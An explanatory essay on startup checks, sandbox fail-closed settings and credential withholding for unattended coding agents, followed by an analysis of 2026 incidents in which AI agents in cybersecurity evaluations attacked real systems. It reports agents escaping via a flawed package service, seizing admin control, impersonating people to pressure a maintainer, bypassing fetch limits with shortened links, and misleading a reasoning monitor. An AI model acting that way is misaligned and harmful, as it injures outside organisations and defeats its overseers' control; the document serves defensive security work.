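Failing open makes most sense when a person is watching. A developer whose laptop lacks one package can still read each command before approving it, and might turn the sandbox off for good if the tool refused to start. Failing closed can also turn a small mistake into a large outage. Anthropic's *Managed settings* says Claude Code ignores an unreadable value for `failIfUnavailable` for this reason, so that the mistake "never stops sessions from starting across your fleet". An administrator who tries to make Claude Code fail closed but types "yes" instead of `true` therefore gets a warning, and Claude Code still fails open.

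The argument for failing closed is stronger for an unattended agent, because nobody is there to read the warning. The company let the agent work alone because it expected a sandbox to confine it, and may have turned off the permission prompts for the same reason. Somebody will notice an agent that won't start, probably the same morning, but an agent without a sandbox can work normally for months without anyone noticing the problem. The coding agent runs unattended and has a shell, so it should fail closed.

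It isn't always clear which value of a setting is stricter. Claude Code replaces many unreadable settings with a stricter value, but it ignores an unreadable `disableAllHooks`. Enforcing that setting would also unload the organization's own hooks, some of which may be security checks.

Documentation can also be inconsistent about how an agent handles an invalid settings file by default. According to *Managed settings*, Claude Code refuses to start when a managed file isn't valid JSON, while Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* described such a file as contributing no settings. An operator can find out what the installed version does by starting it on a test machine with an invalid copy of the file.

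### Refusing, starting with fewer tools, or alerting

An operator has two alternatives to refusing outright. The agent can start without the tools that the failed protection was supposed to limit, or it can start normally while the deployment alerts someone. The company might decide as follows for the coding agent:

| What the check finds | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden write or connection from the shell succeeds | Refuse to start | The shell can run any command, so the damage has no clear limit |
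| The web-fetching tool can reach a blocked host, but the shell can't | Start without that tool | The agent can fix most bugs without it |
| The policy server is down, but the saved policy is the approved version | Start and alert, with a record that expires in an hour | The right rules are in force, but the agent could miss an update |
| The package server is down | Retry, then refuse | The blocked-host test is inconclusive without a successful request for comparison |
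| Test events don't reach the remote log | Refuse to start | Nobody could establish later what the agent did |

To start the agent with fewer tools, the launcher has to remove the web-fetching tool from the agent's software, because telling the model not to use it would be no protection. The startup check then runs again and signs a record with the shorter tool list. The dispatcher's list of approved combinations has to include this one, and the dispatcher should send only tasks that the remaining tools can handle.

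Claude Code reduces its own capabilities in a few cases. If the managed list of blocked hosts contains an invalid entry, it also withholds the managed list of permitted hosts, so the permissions never apply without the accompanying restrictions. It waits up to 30 seconds for Anthropic's server to confirm a saved list of the organization's MCP servers, and starts without those servers if no confirmation arrives. Copilot also reduces its capabilities when `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` is on and it can't download the policy. Its command-line tool and app restrict the affected operations, while the VS Code editor blocks Copilot's features until a download succeeds.

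Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar-looking fallback that reduces protection but keeps the capability. A thread on its user forum is titled *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, after the message users saw. In this mode, Cursor uses a list of approved commands to determine what may run, but runs them without full isolation. In early 2026, one user saw the message every time they used the command-line version. The editor showed no warning, so the user couldn't tell whether its sandbox was working or had failed silently.

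Starting with an alert is reasonable for faults that don't expand what the agent can do. It is also reasonable for a new test whose reliability is still unknown, provided the company sets a date for enforcing it. The alert has to reach someone who can stop the agent.

### Withholding credentials and traffic

A startup check can exit with an error, but an engineer in a hurry can launch the agent without running the check. A refusal can be enforced only if a service on another machine withholds something the agent needs until that service accepts the readiness record. The dispatcher already withholds tasks, but an agent that reads the bug queue itself could find its own. It is harder for an agent to work without credentials or network access.

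For the coding agent, the sequence could be:

1. The launcher starts the container without any real credentials. All its traffic passes through a gateway on another machine, which at first permits only the hosts that the tests need.
2. The startup check runs its tests and sends the signed record to a verifier.
3. If the verifier accepts the record, a credential service issues a token for the code server. The token is valid for 15 minutes and only for the instance coding-agent-0412. The gateway then opens the remaining approved hosts.
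4. The credential service renews the token only while that instance has a valid record.

Model access may be the most effective thing to withhold, since the agent can't choose actions without it. The company's model server can require the same token. The tests can still run without the model because they use scripted tool calls.

The token should stay in the gateway, which attaches it to permitted requests. Copilot's sandbox masks credentials in much the same way as Claude Code's. If the coding agent's gateway worked this way, it could stop inserting the real token as soon as the record lapsed, and the agent's next request would fail. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* warns that, on a developer's own machine, a command the user allows to run outside the sandbox also skips the proxy and may find real secrets in its environment. Keeping the real token off the agent's machine prevents such a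 command from reading it.

When Claude Code starts from a saved copy of the organization's settings, it leaves out the login credentials, proxy addresses and certificate settings in that copy until Anthropic's server confirms the settings. Otherwise, a saved proxy address could redirect the request meant to confirm it. This confirmation doesn't test whether the sandbox works.

An outside service that can stop every agent can also stop them all by failing. With `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` on, nobody can start Claude Code while Anthropic's server is unreachable. Anthropic exempts the login commands so users whose login has expired can log in again. The company's own credential service needs a backup copy and a similar way in for administrators that the agent can't use.

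### The cost of false failures

Healthy agents will sometimes fail a test, because a server was restarting or the network dropped a packet. Suppose the startup check has twelve independent tests and each fails wrongly 0.1% of the time. The chance that at least one stops a healthy agent is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹² ≈ 1.19%

or about 119 starts in 10,000. If an engineer spends 15 minutes on each, that comes to about 30 hours of work. The damage to the check's reputation may be worse. If 10 of the 10,000 starts have a real fault and the check catches them all, only about one stop in thirteen is genuine. Engineers will soon restart the agent without looking, or remove the test that annoys them most.

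Retrying a failed test once nearly eliminates the problem if the second attempt is independent of the first. A test then has to fail wrongly twice in a row, which happens one time in a million, so twelve such tests stop about 0.12 healthy starts in 10,000. Repeating the whole set is less effective and stops about 1.4 in 10,000, because every test gets another chance to fail.

But an immediate retry is rarely independent of the first attempt. If packages.example.com is down for ten minutes, a second request one second later will fail too, and so will the same test on every other agent that starts during the outage. Waiting between attempts helps, as does keeping the small test file on two servers.

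Retries can also hide an intermittent fault. Suppose the company runs two proxies, one has lost its rules, and each request goes to one of them at random. A single request to mirror.example.org then reveals the fault half the time. If the check accepts a pass on the second attempt, it stops the agent only a quarter of the time, when both requests get through.

The check can avoid most of this by retrying only some failures. A timeout or a failed request to a permitted host may be temporary. A forbidden connection that succeeds is direct evidence of a hole in the egress rules, even if a later attempt is refused. The check should therefore never retry a negative test after the forbidden action has succeeded. For other tests, the record should include both attempts so the operator can spot any test that often needs a second try.

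### How a true record becomes false

The coding agent's record describes its protections as of 9:00 and expires at 17:00. Until then, the dispatcher treats the record as current, although many of those protections can change.

Policies are meant to change over time. With Copilot's hourly refresh, a new policy takes about half an hour on average to reach a running client. Files that a company distributes to its own machines take effect only after a restart, according to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*. So for a while after a change, some agents will be running policy 42 and others policy 43. The dispatcher has to accept both approved combinations during the changeover and stop accepting the old one at a set time.

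The sandbox's limits can also change after startup. When someone edits Claude Code's lists of readable and writable paths during a session, the new lists apply from the next sandboxed command. If a user approves a request to an unlisted host, that host stays allowed for the rest of the session. The sandbox prevents its own commands from editing the settings files that Claude Code loads, since a command could otherwise give itself more access. This protection is lost if someone turns off the sandbox's file restrictions.

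A Copilot user can turn off the sandbox during a session unless the company's policy forbids it. In the app, turning it off from a permission prompt lasts only until the session restarts. A check that restarted the session before testing would therefore find the sandbox on and miss the time it was off. The user can also approve a single command to run outside the sandbox. A later test would probably miss that too, so the company needs a log of such approvals or a policy that forbids them.

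Some changes happen outside the agent's settings. An MCP server's operator can change what a tool does. Anthropic's example firewall looks up the addresses of its permitted hosts when the container starts, but cloud providers reassign addresses. After a few weeks, the firewall might block a host the agent needs and permit whoever now uses that host's old address.

### Repeating the tests

Repeating the affected test when a setting changes is the quickest way to detect a harmful change. A newly permitted host should trigger a policy digest comparison and another pair of network tests. A new tool needs its own tests of valid and forbidden calls, and a change to the sandbox should trigger all the sandbox tests.

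Claude Code can run an operator's script, called a ConfigChange hook, when it detects a changed settings file. According to Anthropic, the hook doesn't run when managed settings arrive from device-management software or Anthropic's console. An operator therefore can't rely on the hook alone, because it misses the organization's own policy updates. A program outside the agent could compute the digest of the effective policy every few minutes, which takes very little compute, and run the tests whenever the digest changes. An authorized change to policy 43 would then produce a new record, but the agent would stop if the tests found a stray host in the policy.

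No program will detect every change, so the full set of tests should also run at regular intervals. If the tests run every T minutes and a fault appears at a random moment, the next run starts T/2 minutes later on average. With hourly tests, a fault goes undetected for an average of 30 minutes and a maximum of 60, plus the time the tests take.

Intermittent faults last longer. If a test detects a fault with probability q each time it runs, the average delay is

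T/2 + T(1 − q)/q

With hourly tests and the two proxies from the earlier example, where q is one half, this comes to 90 minutes. A fault that lasts five minutes has about a one in twelve chance of being present during an hourly test.

More frequent tests also produce more false failures. If the company tests 10,000 sessions at startup and then seven more times during an eight-hour day, it can expect about 955 false failures without retries, compared with 119 from the startup tests alone. With one independent retry of each failed test, it can expect about one. A company that tests often therefore needs to make its tests reliable first.

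### Expiry and work in progress

An expiry time protects against the repeat tests no longer running. If the record isn't replaced, it expires and the agent loses its access, even if no one notices the problem. The record should last a little longer than the interval between tests, so that one late run doesn't interrupt work. With hourly tests, 90 minutes would be reasonable. The coding agent's eight-hour record lasts too long, because the dispatcher could keep accepting it for up to eight hours after the tests stopped.

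Credentials also need to expire quickly. Suppose the tests run every hour, tokens last 15 minutes and the credential service can't cancel a token early. After a fault appears, the agent keeps its access for 37.5 minutes on average and 75 at most, ignoring the time the tests take. A gateway that can cut off the agent as soon as a test fails reduces the average to 30 minutes and the maximum to 60.

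A session left open for weeks can also keep running a version of Claude Code with a known flaw. An organization can set a minimum version, but Anthropic explains that this only stops an outdated copy from starting and doesn't end a session that is already running. To limit how long this lasts, the organization can set a maximum session length, after which the agent has to restart and pass the full check.

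When a repeat test fails, the agent may be halfway through a task. The makers of cryptographic modules disagreed about whether such work must stop, but for the coding agent the order of steps matters more. The gateway should cut off the network and the credentials first, since stolen data can't be recalled, and the launcher should then pause the container. Half-finished edits in the project folder do little harm and can wait for review. The company should keep the paused container instead of deleting it, because an investigator may need to know what the agent did between the last successful test and the failed one.

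## Would startup checks have prevented the 2026 breaches from AI test environments?

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real systems on the internet. A startup check would probably have prevented most or all of Anthropic's incidents, because a connection that should have been closed was open. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about, so an ordinary check would probably have passed. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so a check would have found nothing wrong. These judgments are based on the organizations' own accounts, not on experiments.

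The incidents also happened in evaluations rather than in products. The testers wanted to measure how well the models could carry out a cyberattack, so they told the agents to break into something and removed safeguards that might have stopped them. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during such a test. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed coding agent would attack anyone. They are relevant to a deployed agent only by analogy, because its network could also have an open connection, a flawed service or an overly broad permission.

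### An open connection that neither partner knew about

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organization's systems. All three involved environments from Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for Anthropic. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a machine to find hidden information.

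Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model broke into a third organization's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction because the models hadn't escaped from their environment, which was already connected to the internet.

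Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, which the July review had missed. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in an environment that came from the same partner and had the same kind of fault. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, leaving a total of four incidents in seven runs.

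A test that requests a forbidden site would have failed on any machine with the open connection, because the request would have succeeded. If that failure had kept the agent from starting, the run would not have happened. In July, Anthropic drew a more modest conclusion, writing that validating all internet access paths beforehand, along with monitoring the logs in real time, "would have helped to surface the problem sooner." By September, Anthropic believed that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

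A startup check's result would have depended on where the test ran. The container in the Opus 4.7 runs had direct internet access, so a request from the agent's own shell should have revealed the fault. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action, out of nearly 1,900, using credentials it found in the exercise, so a test from its starting machine might have passed. To catch that case, Irregular would have had to run the test from every machine the agent could take over during the exercise. The company with the coding agent has the same problem if the agent can log in to a build server, because the server may have looser network rules than the sandbox.

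The test would also have needed the right expected result. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. If the engineers who wrote the check had believed that the exercise included internet access, they would have expected the request to succeed, and the check would have passed despite the fault. Whoever writes the prompt should therefore also approve the list of sites that must be unreachable. Anthropic could also have asked Irregular for a signed readiness record before each run and withheld Claude until it received one.

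The open connection rarely led to visible harm, which is the strongest argument for a test here. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, though the rate among runs that really had an open connection must have been higher, since the review also covered runs in which Claude only might have had one. Even so, a tester could have waited a long time for something to go wrong, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. A network test would have shown whether the connection was open before the first run. A failed test in January might also have led the partners to inspect their other environments before April, when the earliest of the incidents disclosed in July took place.

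### A flaw in a permitted service

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access. They could install software packages only through an internal service that kept copies from public registries, much like the coding agent's package mirror. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to reach the internet. They were looking for solutions to their test and suspected that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

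The timeline OpenAI later published gives a fairly good idea of what a blocked-site test would have returned. On 6 July, after engineers had rebuilt the package service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed with an error. On 8 July, agents reached an outside site. The next day, OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent's attempt to connect to the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service.

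An ordinary test that tried to connect directly to a forbidden site would therefore probably have passed on all three days. A test that sent a simple request through the package service would probably have passed too, at least on 6 July. The readiness record would have been accurate, because the rules did block those requests, but the agents would still have got out. Repeating the tests every hour would not have helped much, since an ordinary request can keep failing while a specially constructed one succeeds.

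Running a blocked-site test from the package service's own machine might have given a more useful answer. The service could evidently connect to sites that had nothing to do with packages, including a public bug tracker, so the test would probably have reached such a site and failed. That result would have shown that nothing else prevented a compromised package service from reaching the internet, though it would not have identified the flaw. An operator could then have restricted the service to the few registries it needed. The agents might still have found another route, perhaps through one of those registries, but it would have been harder.

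OpenAI also had earlier warnings that it could have turned into startup tests. By 26 May, agents in a training run had reached the internet through a flaw in the same service, and an internal team noticed some of the forbidden access at about that time. A startup test for this path would probably have failed in early June, when agents were still reaching outside sites through the service. It might not have caught the July path, which OpenAI describes as a separate and previously unknown vulnerability.

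In late June, agents took administrative control of the package service and added user accounts and plug-ins to it. If each new evaluation had begun by comparing the service's accounts and settings with an approved list, the next one would probably have detected the changes. Instead, OpenAI's responders found them on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had taken the service down. This is a reason for startup checks to cover the services an agent depends on, even though they run outside its sandbox.

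OpenAI's staff might also have overruled a failed startup check and let the evaluation go ahead. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. They may have reasoned that strange network activity is normal in a test of hacking skills.

OpenAI's plans now include stricter network limits at two independent layers, automated probes that test whether controls work, and regular searches by its own models for new vulnerabilities. "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once," OpenAI writes, because production environments change quickly. The searches matter most for this kind of breach, since a startup check can't discover unknown flaws.

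### Internet access by design

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, in simulated networks where the agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent broke out of its sandbox.

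AISI had opened the network so that the agents could download tools. No site was off limits, so the correct entry for a blocked-site test in the readiness record would have been "not applicable", and the evaluation would have started. If an engineer had copied the test from a sealed evaluation, it would have failed on every run until somebody removed it, and the evaluation would then have started.

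A readiness record could still have helped indirectly. AISI had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. If the record had required a named person to approve the exception, and the approval had expired every few months, somebody would have had to reconsider it. They might well have renewed it, since open access was common in such evaluations and AISI did not expect agents to use it against real people.

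AISI now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding detailed network controls to its cyber exercises, as its other evaluations already had. A startup check will be able to test these controls, but it could miss a gap in them. Agents often download tools from GitHub, which is also where the agent proposed its malicious code. A list of permitted sites that included GitHub could pass every blocked-site test and still let an agent propose malicious code there. AISI would have to allow downloads while blocking new accounts and posts, and then test both.

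In this case, monitoring was more useful than any startup test could have been. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. But the unsanctioned behavior had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from a general system rather than a monitor built to watch the evaluation.

### Tasks that agents couldn't complete as intended

Startup checks can also test whether permitted requests succeed, and in several of the incidents one seems to have failed. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it found the real company with the same name. The internal research model couldn't reach its target and then scanned about 9,000 others. If those targets were offline, trying to connect to each one before the agent started would have revealed the problem. This kind of positive test might have prevented these attacks even if nobody had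 thought to test for internet access.

OpenAI's figures suggest that impossible tasks contributed to its incident as well. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board they had set up inside the package service. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the agent wrongly believe it had to go out of scope to solve the challenge. Faulty tasks aren't the whole explanation, though, because in other runs the agents had what they needed and went out of scope anyway.

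A connection test takes seconds, but it can't show that a challenge has a solution. Somebody has to solve the challenge beforehand to confirm that. In the January incident, according to Anthropic, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Another quick startup check could confirm that an agent's command for ending a task works. This check is as relevant to coding agents as to agents in hacking exercises.

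### Anthropic's requirements for evaluation partners

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

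- By default, the evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's programming interface. The partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before a run, the model under test examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The partner confirms that the challenge has a solution.
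- The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are in scope. It phrases limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access".
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

Anthropic's requirement to verify isolation before every evaluation is close to a startup check. But Anthropic doesn't specify how to verify isolation, so a partner could comply by reading the configuration without attempting a connection. Anthropic also doesn't ask for a signed record of the result.

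The escape attempt tests for the kind of flaw that OpenAI's agents found. It takes much longer than a blocked-site test, so partners would probably do it when they build or change an environment, not every time they start an agent. A failed attempt also provides limited reassurance, because a later model, or the same model with more time, might succeed. Anthropic recommends testing at length because evaluations can involve thousands of runs.

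Phrasing limits as instructions rather than as facts is an easy improvement. If somebody misconfigures the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat a real website as part of the simulation, while "You should not access the internet" still applies. But instructions can lose their effect over a long run. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the incident where it was close to a harmful action, and inserted a reminder of what was in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction in the opening prompt would be a poor substitute for a closed network.

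Real-time monitoring covers what happens after startup, but its reliability depends on what the monitor reads. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. A separate monitor, which reviewed the models' written reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was a simulation. A log of outgoing connections avoids this weakness because it records a connection to a public website regardless of what the model thinks the website is. Reasoning can still be useful evidence, as OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

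### METR's investigations and the October report

Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its incident. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers how the agents behaved. It is of limited use for judging what a network test would have returned, and OpenAI's own timeline is a better source for that.

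In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. AISI also planned a METR review but had not settled the scope when it published its account. For startup checks, such reviews would be most useful if they established which machines in each exercise could reach the internet, because that determines where a test would have had to start.

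Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes behavior that Anthropic considers much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal real-world impact. Some of the examples may come from ordinary internal work, which is a closer analogy to a deployed coding agent. Anthropic sorts them into four categories: Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

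A startup check might have caught the problem with shortened links. If the tool was meant to block certain sites, a test could have given it a harmless short link to a forbidden page and checked that the tool refused to follow it. The incident with the sensitive form is more like AISI's case. Claude could reach the website, and may have needed to, so a network test would have passed. To prevent the submission, a validator would have had to distinguish reading a page from sending a form, and the startup check would have had to test whether the validator could do so.
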